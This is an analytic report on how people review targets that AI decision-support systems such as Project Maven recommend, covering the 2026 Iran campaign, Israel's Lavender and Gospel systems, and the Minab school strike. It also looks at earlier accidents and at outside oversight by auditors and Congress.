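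People can therefore refuse a target when they check the label, when they select targets and when a commander considers the request. The demonstrations are good evidence that these steps exist, but they do not show what the commander sees. For the fuel depot, the request might include the dated photographs and an analyst's doubts about the tanker trucks, or just the word "military" and a list of available missiles. Software may also help estimate civilian harm. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, includes collateral damage estimates among the targeting tasks that AI performs. A commander who gets both the target and the estimate from software has less independent evidence for a refusal.

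The role of the language models is less clear. Anonymous sources told Lyngaas that tools such as Claude had flagged potential targets in Iran. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes a smaller role, in which the language models speed up the work that leads to a decision but do not find targets in images. The difference matters for review because an analyst can compare a yellow box with the picture inside it, while a site that a language model has picked out of thousands of text reports is much harder to check.

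### Early users in Somalia and Syria

Maven's first users refused it. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson recounts that the Pentagon sent early algorithms to an American base in Somalia. The software assessed each video frame separately, so its labels flickered, and it marked far too many objects. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software.

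After analysts rejected an early version of the software, the Maven team sent someone who understood drone analysis to work with them. Together they adjusted details such as whether to mark a person with an open box or a solid blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. The analysts began to accept the software after an algorithm detected somebody hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed. They had been able to reject the early version because they could still do their job without it. A much smaller staff that depends on the software for its targets would find it harder to reject.

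A 2019 strike in Syria shows what can go wrong after a correct detection. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, relies on Manson's book for its account of Maven's role in the strike. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and badly wounded a third, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

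If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat. The commander had to judge whether they were a threat in the middle of a raid, with most of the surveillance aimed at the compound.

Shabibi also finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where recorded harm rose after Maven arrived in December 2017. Maven did not necessarily cause the rise. The first Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year, which could have increased harm with or without AI.

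### Twenty people and a thousand decisions an hour

The best-known claim about Maven is that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using it matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and is widely considered the most efficient in American history. The claim comes from Probasco's study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop the software. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors without naming them and watched one of the exercises.

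A researcher reported this figure from exercises, and her paper does not explain how the corps measured performance or how many mistakes either cell made. Tech Brew later applied the figure to the war in Iran, where the number of people reviewing targets is not public. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, so a wrong approval could not kill civilians.

Cutting staff this much doesn't have to reduce scrutiny. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that intelligence staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software does the gathering, 20 people might study each target as carefully as 2,000 did. But Cukor was describing his own project's achievement, and some of the 2,000 probably noticed problems while they gathered the data.

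Probasco describes a hope among Army leaders that firing units would one day make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. This differs from the common claim that Maven can make 1,000 recommendations an hour. If 20 people had to make 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That might be enough to dismiss a target that is obviously a bus, but not to phone another agency about a depot.

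### The pace of the Iran campaign

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total passed 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, which cites a Central Command fact sheet. That is an average of about 340 a day, about a third of the first day's pace. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a similar CSIS figure of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

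Officials credit AI with much of the speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said it had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He did not name Maven, but Manson told Hendrix that her own reporting confirms its use. She also pointed out that the thousand targets on the first day were not necessarily due to AI. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax.

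The number of targets struck in a day does not show how many the staff reviewed that day. Planners can prepare strikes on fixed sites such as air bases months before a war, so some of the first day's targets may have had long reviews. Others were probably mobile launchers that nobody had seen before that morning. Without a breakdown of the targets, it is unclear whether a thousand strikes in a day were carefully prepared, hastily approved or a mix of both.

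Counts of recommendations and strikes also do not show how often commanders approved what a system recommended. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day and that about 900 strikes took place in 12 hours. The ratio of these figures, nearly 90 per cent, is not an approval rate, because they cover different periods and neither counts the targets that commanders approved. A single target can also have several options and take several strikes.

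| Claim | What the figure counts | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people match more than 2,000 | Performance in exercises | Researcher, from unnamed interviews and observation |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | A goal, including dismissals | Army leaders, through the same researcher |
| More than 1,000 options on day one | Recommendations | Press report |
| More than 1,000 targets every 24 hours | Capacity to attack | Named former commander, General Kurilla |
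| More than 13,000 targets in 38 days | Targets struck | Central Command |
| Targets approved or refused in Iran | No public figure | Nobody |

Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, as Nadibaidze and colleagues report. She stressed that people had double-checked Maven's recommendations and that it did not decide on strikes. Her statement does not specify how long the checks took or how many recommendations failed them.

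### How accurate is Maven?

In early 2024, Bloomberg reported the only well-known comparison between Maven and human analysts. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and much less often in snow. The models have changed greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the system that Central Command used in 2026.

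Later claims are more favourable but less precise. In May 2024 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the agency responsible for Maven's image-recognition models, said that the models equalled or exceeded human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote his statement without test results. CSIS believes that Maven has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises but gives no error rate. No newer comparison appears to be public.

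Even a new figure of 60 or 90 per cent would need explaining. A figure of 90 per cent could mean that the software finds 90 of every 100 tanks and misses ten, or that 90 of every 100 objects it labels as tanks are tanks, which leaves reviewers ten errors to catch. The second figure is far more useful for judging review. The most useful figure would be the share of labels that are still wrong after an analyst has checked them, because the commander sees only the checked labels.

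Users can sometimes catch a decline in accuracy that an average would hide. Soldiers in Probasco's study noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. They could do this because the exercises ran alongside a 90-day cycle of development and feedback. In a campaign with 300 targets a day, someone would still have to find time to compare the failures and spot the pattern.

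### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed claims about hasty review come from Gaza. The Israeli military uses Gospel, which mainly suggests buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. According to Tech Brew, former Israeli chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said that one system could generate about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously. He also told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the military attacked about half of the new targets. Kochavi was well placed to know, but his figure does not show how often reviewers rejected targets, because some of the other half may have been low priorities or awaiting an attack.

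In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers, who said that the Lavender software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said that for junior suspects, some reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian marked because he had a militant's old phone.

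The officers also said that the military had approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. If this is right, the main human decision was to accept an error rate of about 10 per cent, and the 20-second checks could do little to lower it. On a list of 37,000 people, that rate would mean about 3,700 were listed wrongly, although the military did not attack everyone on the list.

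The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and that the systems are used only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage. Other staff then corroborate the information and try to minimise civilian harm, and legal advisers check the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. The commander is supposed to start from the underlying sensor data, the dates of the images and the intercepted communications.

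That review would be thorough and would take far longer than 20 seconds. But it is what the rules require, and the officers were describing what they did in the first weeks of a war. Both accounts could be true if the military relaxed its procedures for junior suspects or if some units ignored them.

Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. They base this on Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 investigation for the Washington Post, but her reporting is less reassuring than their summary. People familiar with the system told her that the military had once required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one when the war began. A soldier also said that some poorly trained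 troops had attacked people without any such confirmation.

Her account implies that the length of the final check matters less than the evidence behind it. Twenty seconds may be plenty if two analysts have already confirmed the suspect's identity from separate sources and the reviewer only has to make sure the file is complete, but it is far too short if nobody else has checked. All these witnesses were anonymous, and the military has not released files that would show how often each case arose. Still, separate groups of reporters heard similar accounts from people inside the system, which is enough to establish that some reviews fell well short of the official procedure.

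### Ukraine

Ukraine's forces use decision support systems such as Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield reports and recommend responses. In 2022 an American targeting cell that used Maven also helped them. Manson told Bateman that the algorithms were poor at first because engineers had not adapted them to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans collected new images and had companies retrain the models overnight.

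The Americans ran the software and passed on what they called "points of information", which stopped just short of the legal definition of a target, and the Ukrainians decided whether to attack. This gave the Ukrainians a real veto in principle, and they had their own drones and troops nearby to check the information. But they sometimes responded within seconds of an American detection, so they may often have taken the information on trust. A column of tanks on the road to Kyiv was also much easier to verify than a name in a database or a fuel depot in a town.

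### The arguments for and against

Defenders of these systems have a good case that people missed things without them. General Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. Software that connects a new photograph with an old intelligence report could give a reviewer reason to reject a strike as well as to approve one.

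Earlier warning is another benefit. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, credits AI with cutting the time to send threat intelligence to aircraft from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. A pilot warned of a missile within seconds may survive, and a false alarm often leads only to an unnecessary turn. This is a strong argument for sending warnings quickly, but not for approving strikes as quickly, because a false alarm in a strike decision can kill civilians.

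Officials also emphasise that commanders still make the decisions. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula sees a critical difference between software that supports the kill chain and software that controls it. There is no public evidence that Maven launches strikes by itself, so the defenders appear to be right on this point.

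Critics doubt that the final human decision is much of a check. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House warned in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that human targeting decisions could become "a mere formality". Fortune (2026) reports that Craig Jones, who has written a book on military lawyers, thinks recommendations can now arrive faster than people can think. A paper from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes how operators keep the authority to decide but have less time to deliberate because of the pace of operations. Fecteau, a lieutenant colonel who works with AI, fears that reviewers will confirm the model's logic instead of challenging it.

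These critics are all inferring from how fast the systems work and how people behave under pressure. None claims to have watched a reviewer in Iran approve a target without reading the file. Experiments on automation bias make their concern plausible but do not confirm it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* argues more modestly that the risk of error rises as the time to review each target falls. This is hard to dispute if everything else stays the same. Defenders reply that it does not, because the software also does some of the work that used to take up the reviewer's time.

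Another criticism would apply even if reviewers approved every target carefully. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether more strikes will win the war, and he thinks leaders have confused generating targets with winning. Nine months after the campaign began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Someone reviewing a strike on a single fuel depot cannot address this problem, because the depot may be a good target even if the campaign isn't working.

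### The figures that would settle the argument

Both sides could be describing the same command accurately, because the figures needed to decide between them are not public. According to Shabibi, even the number of strikes Maven has aided in Iraq and Syria since 2017 is still classified.

The most obvious gap is the share of proposals that people refuse at each stage. Suppose that software marks 10,000 objects, analysts dismiss 9,000 of them, and commanders approve 990 of the remaining 1,000. People have refused about 90 per cent of what the software marked, even though the commanders' approval rate of 99 per cent looks like a rubber stamp. If analysts had dismissed only 100 objects and commanders had approved the same 99 per cent of the rest, the critics would have a much stronger case.

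The time reviewers spent on each target file would show whether they had a chance to refuse it. Long reviews of a few difficult targets can raise the average enough to hide thousands of very short ones, so it would be more useful to count the files that received under a minute, and how many of those had already gone through a longer review.

If reviewers refuse targets almost entirely because no aircraft are available or the target has moved, they are managing a schedule. If they also refuse targets because a label was wrong or families lived too close, that would be evidence that they are examining the targets. Publishing the reasons for refusals might reveal which kinds of site the software misidentifies, which an enemy could exploit, so the military has a fair argument for keeping the details secret. That argument is weaker for totals from a campaign that has ended.

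Someone would still have to check a sample of the decisions to judge whether the refusals were correct, as with the archives of rejected plans. Maven already handles approval requests and can store damage assessments, so much of the necessary data probably exists.

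## Accident inquiries: the Minab school strike and earlier cases

After a disaster, investigators can often see records that armed forces otherwise keep secret. They can question everyone who handled a target and compare their accounts with the computer records. Inquiries cover only reviews that failed, which is the opposite bias to that of the archives of rejected plans, but they can show how a particular error got through.

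### Two crews with minutes to decide

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, compared the crew's testimony with the data Aegis had recorded. Several men remembered a descending F-14 fighter transmitting a military identification code, but the recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code.

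The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire less than four minutes after he learned of the possible threat. In that time an officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to distort the data without realising it.

Nobody in the crew seems to have read the correct altitude and decided that Aegis was wrong, so the case doesn't quite fit algorithm aversion, which is how Kahn and colleagues treat it. Aegis had the correct altitude, but it was hard for a hurried crew to find. The large screens in front of Rogers didn't show altitude, so he depended on a crew member to read it from a smaller display and call it out, and the man called out falling numbers. Some later analysts also blame the way Aegis numbered aircraft. It had given the airliner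 a new track number and reused the old one for a different plane, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong altitude.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot air-defence system made the opposite mistake by accepting wrong classifications. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry considered the software's criteria for such missiles too broad. It also thought the jet's identification equipment had probably failed, and noted that the battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment.

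The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the jet would have changed course and the software would probably have reclassified it.

On 2 April another misclassification killed Lieutenant Nathan White, whose American F/A-18 the software had identified as a ballistic missile. After the first accident, commanders had told crews to keep their launchers on standby, which gave the crews a veto over firing. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer then ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so the crew unintentionally gave up their veto by following the order, and the battery fired.

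In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot units engaged only nine enemy missiles. Software that mistook one flight in a thousand for a missile would have reported about 41 false missiles and nine real ones. The task force recommended giving operators more control, supported by new displays and training.

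The Vincennes inquiry supports training crews to trust their displays more, while the Patriot inquiry supports the opposite. Both crews needed a quick way to check their beliefs against a separate source, and neither had one that worked in the time available.

### The school in Minab

The officers who chose targets for the first day of the Iran war had more time than either crew, but they failed to catch an error that was years old. On the morning of 28 February 2026, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, while children were in class. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader.

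Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182. Iranian state media gave the highest figure, 168 children and 14 teachers, as Aydogan (2026) reports for the Turkish agency Anadolu. The investigative outlet Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, gave the lowest detailed count, 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives 157, including 123 children.

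The highest total may count the teachers twice, because OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026) gives 168 as a reported total for pupils, teachers and other staff together. In March an Iranian-American journalist, Banafsheh Zand, objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) that all the figures came from the regime. This was an overstatement, because Human Rights Watch (2026) had already matched some of the listed names with names on body bags and caskets. But the later counts aren't wholly independent of Iranian officials, since Shalev reports that Minab's prosecutor also gave 156 dead, with the same numbers of children and teachers.

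Within days of the strike, American investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible, as Reuters reporters Stewart and Ali first revealed in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Central Command then appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the general submitted his findings in April.

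The Pentagon has not published its report on the Minab school strike. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff they planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to release it. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had given no official cause for the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report that relays The Atlantic.

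Most of what the public knows about the review of this target therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN and Bloomberg. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its sources include officials directly involved in the Pentagon inquiry, who said they could share only part of what they knew.

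### One record through the review chain

The building probably entered the target database for a good reason, since satellite images from 2013 show it inside the military compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the database and gives each site an identifying number, but nobody updated the record to reflect the change. A former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialists usually designate a building years in advance, under several layers of oversight, and may not look at it again until someone considers a strike.

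At least one analyst looked at the building again in 2019 and noticed the changes, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier Bloomberg story, adds that people reviewed the building several times without updating its record. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The analyst's note gave a clear warning seven years before the strike, but a commander could have seen it only if someone had retyped it into the main database.

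The military's images were also about seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. Their age is often given as the reason for the mistake, but it explains little because images from 2019 should have shown a school. One taken in 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times. Either nobody studied the pictures closely or the staff relied on an even older description. CNN's sources support the second possibility. In Aydogan's summary, they said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, including the data on the base next to the school, was more than ten years old.

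Analysts tried to update the records before the war but did not finish. They began with mobile targets and sites that posed a greater threat, and left fixed places such as the one in Minab until later. That order makes sense for protecting American forces, since missile launchers move, but it protects civilians poorly because the people inside a building can change while its location stays the same.

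The targeting platform had alerts that prompted users to re-verify old information. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders set these alerts aside and approved the targets. Two of them said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. "It was obviously old info," one source said. The commanders had the power to refuse the targets, and the alerts gave them their best reason to do so, although the alerts apparently indicated only that a record was old. No report suggests that an alert identified the building as a school.

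It is still unclear whether the target went through vetting, the optional check of the underlying intelligence. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but no public account establishes that it asked the intelligence agencies to vet them. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Even if vetting took place, it might have missed the mistake, which was in the database of the Defense Intelligence Agency, one of the agencies that do the vetting. An analyst who opened the same record would have found the same label, and extra reviewers are less useful when they share errors.

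Specialists in civilian harm never reviewed the site. The Pentagon had built up teams of these specialists after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Their work included mapping the civilian surroundings, assessing who was present and suggesting less dangerous ways to strike. About 200 people once did this work across the department. Hegseth cut that number by roughly 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that officials later refilled a few of Central Command's posts to help with the Iran campaign.

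Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that no specialist saw the target because there were too few specialists and because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Even a full team of ten would have missed the school if nobody had shown them the target list. Their review had become routine but was never mandatory.

The staff entered the site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven included it in its recommendations for the first day. Preparing such a list used to take hours, and Maven reduced much of the work to several minutes. The inquiry officials said that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials did not know why. People had attached the label to the site years before, and nothing in these accounts suggests that an image-recognition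 model mistook the school for a base.

Lawyers, commanders and launch crews normally take part in the last stages before a strike, but the public accounts do not describe what they did in this case. A lawyer reviewing a target labelled "Guard naval facility" has little reason to object. The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly to coordinates set in advance, so no pilot was there to notice a playground. Fox News mentions reports of two strikes about 40 minutes apart, which might have given someone time to call off the second, but witnesses interviewed by Drop Site described explosions in quick succession, which would have left no time to do so.

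The review after the strike also stopped early. The military assesses bomb damage in three stages, and it finished the first two within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all available imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July, although it would normally follow any noteworthy strike. They also said Central Command had restricted the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers, while other commanders who might have learned from the interviews were still striking targets in Iran.

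A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the agencies that would carry out that stage might have contributed to the error. That is a reasonable argument for keeping an agency from judging its own work, but it doesn't justify withholding the lessons from people who were still choosing targets.

### Three accounts of responsibility

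The officials who described the Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg blamed an accumulation of small failures rather than a single decision. In their account, the intelligence was out of date, the White House's demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time to check it, the civilian-harm staff was missing, and some personnel relied too heavily on AI. CNN's sources put more of the blame on the commanders who set aside the alerts.

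In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel appointed by the Human Rights Council, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This is consistent with Bloomberg's account, in which the building itself was on the list, but conflicts with early reports such as KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, which described a strike meant for the base next door. The difference matters because the review of the target would have had little bearing on a missile that was aimed at the base and missed.

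The mission concluded that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and that its failure to verify the target was reckless rather than merely negligent. The set-aside alerts are the best public evidence for this view, but it is debatable whether they are enough. A commander who knows that hundreds of records are old knows that some are probably wrong, but may not know that a particular building is likely to be civilian. The mission does not have to meet the criminal standard of proof. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times without a reply. The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

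The UN mission and the Pentagon officials also disagree about why the site was targeted. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission believed that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. In Bloomberg's account, the site was on the list because of its old label. If the mission is right, planners had a recent report about a person, and the main failure was not checking it. The 2019 note would then be less important, though a planner who had read it would still have known that the report placed the commander in a primary school.

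Palantir denies that Maven was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't promise. The denial may therefore be correct even if Maven's users expected more than Palantir had agreed to provide. Former senior officers now work for Palantir inside Central Command's headquarters, close to those users, to keep the software running.

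All these sources benefit from placing the blame elsewhere. Intelligence officials look better if commanders ignored their alerts, commanders look better if the database was wrong, and Palantir looks better if its customers misunderstood the product. The points on which the accounts agree are more reliable than any single account. CNN and Bloomberg both found outdated data, haste and a missing civilian-harm review, but the claim of reliance on Maven comes mainly from Bloomberg's sources.

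### Bad data, haste, staff cuts or too much trust

These explanations are compatible, and removing any one of the causes might have saved the school. But they lead to different predictions about the campaign's other targets, which investigators with access to the files could test.

| Explanation | Where similar errors should appear | What might have saved the school |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Fixed sites with old records, in any week of the war | The 2019 note in the main database |
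| Haste | Targets approved just before the war, with far fewer errors later | A few more days, or leaving out sites with alerts |
| Staff cuts | Sites near civilians, mostly at commands that lost their specialists | A civilian-harm review |
| Too much trust in AI | Lists built in Maven, more than similar lists built by hand | Users who knew that Maven did not check for stale data |

Bad data can cause such a disaster without any AI. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that the military's databases still had the embassy at its former address, so the later checks found nothing wrong. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target and telephoned colleagues, but the bomber flew anyway. The Minab case is closely similar,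 including a warning that never reached the right person. Unlike the 1999 record, however, the record for the Minab target carried an alert. The commanders in 2026 knew that their data was old, so bad data can't completely explain the strike.

Commanders went ahead because they were in a hurry. Suppose half of the first day's 1,000 targets carried alerts and re-checking each one took an hour. The work would have taken 500 hours, or about two days for the 20 reviewers in the earlier example. Commanders wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and delaying the whole attack might have led to American deaths. But they could have struck the verified targets first and left old, fixed sites until the third day, though the attack would then have been less of a surprise.

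In October, more than 70 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about what they called a "continued pattern of civilian casualties". This suggests that haste was not the only cause of mistakes, since they should otherwise have become much rarer after the opening rush. But the letter is weaker evidence than an error rate would be, and later strikes may also have hit the right targets and killed people nearby, which is a different kind of failure.

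The effect of the staff cuts is harder to judge. If a civilian-harm review takes half an hour, one person would need more than twelve working weeks to review 1,000 targets, while ten people would need little over one. The cuts could therefore have made a full review impossible. Mapping the civilian surroundings is also the task that would lead someone to a current satellite photograph of a playground. But the officials Bloomberg interviewed thought it unclear whether the check would have raised questions. The best test would be the team's record before the cuts, especially how often it found a school or clinic that the target database had missed.

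The evidence for over-trust in AI is the weakest of the four. It rests on officials' descriptions of what some personnel expected, and it fits poorly with CNN's account. Relying on Maven to flag stale data would be automation bias, but overriding a correct alert is closer to algorithm aversion. Both could have happened in the same headquarters. The alerts were in the databases and the target-development platform, and it isn't clear whether they also appeared in Maven. If they didn't, a junior officer who saw a target list in Maven without alerts might have assumed that the software had checked it, while a senior officer might have known about the alerts and overridden them.

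Trust in the software may also have contributed indirectly, by making the pace seem safe. The hours Maven saved could have gone into checking old sites, but only if commanders had ordered it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, put the responsibility on the command. He told Bloomberg that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence and that targeting had withered as a profession over two decades.

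On the public evidence, the old record best explains why the school was on the target list, and haste best explains why it stayed there. Better software might have fixed the problem with the record, but the haste was a choice by people who already had a warning.

### The re-check added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it looks for "factors that would disqualify a target" and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said it had already caught some anomalies. If so, the Minab record was probably not the only bad one, which supports the bad-data explanation.

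The function does some of what users had wrongly believed Maven was already doing. Whether it would have prevented the strike on the school depends on which sources it checks. If it compares a target only with other entries in the main database, it would have found no conflict, because those entries consistently listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. To detect the error, it would have needed access to the system that held the 2019 note, recent commercial images, or an ordinary online map.

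A re-check could also make people less careful, as Sagan warned backups can. A test with planted files could measure this effect if it included converted buildings that the function is known to miss and had analysts work both with and without the function.

Bloomberg's source did not say how many anomalies the function has caught or how many of its flags were false. It is also unclear whether the function holds a flagged target until a person clears it. If it doesn't, a commander in a hurry can disregard the new warning as easily as the old ones.

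## Checks from outside the chain of command

As far as public accounts show, everyone who handled the Minab target before the strike worked for the Pentagon or one of its contractors. Auditors and members of Congress work for neither, and the companies that supply AI models can refuse to sell them. None of these outsiders depends on a commander for promotion, so they can object more freely than a staff officer. But they know far less about any particular strike and don't review individual targets. They can affect an attack on the fuel depot only through the software, the rules or the money behind it.

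### What auditors can do

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can question officials and examine records, but it cannot order the Pentagon to change anything. On 14 October 2026 it published a survey of ten officials helping to build ten weapons and tools from the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ, the ten include projects to identify targets automatically and improve tactical decisions, so the survey covers some decision support as well as weapons.

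Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, which careful teams are supposed to do. The other four may have had safer projects, or they may not have looked very hard. It is more worrying that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and that three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment. Without monitoring, a fault like the one soldiers in Probasco's exercises noticed when the weather changed could last for months.

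Ten projects are too few to say much about the other 300. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, and most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps teach its staff about responsible AI. Only three were filled in February 2026, or one person for every hundred projects, and GAO thought the department unlikely to fill the rest. These staffing figures don't depend on a sample. GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the shortage and set out more clearly what its AI oversight office does and when it meets. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. Eight days is too short a time to judge, although Hegseth's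 views don't suggest urgency. In January he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

GAO could learn more by reviewing individual targeting decisions than by conducting a survey. If it checked 400 of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran and 2 per cent of those 400 were wrong, it would find about eight errors. At an hour per file, the review would take one auditor ten weeks. It would come too late to prevent those errors, but it would provide an error rate, which neither Maven's defenders nor its critics now have.

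The Pentagon's inspector general is closer to the operations but less independent. The office reviewed civilian-harm policy in May 2026 and, like GAO, can only recommend changes. By law, the Secretary of Defense can stop an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he considers this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress. Target files contain this kind of material, so an inquiry into how a command approved its targets could depend on the consent of the official who had pressed for speed.

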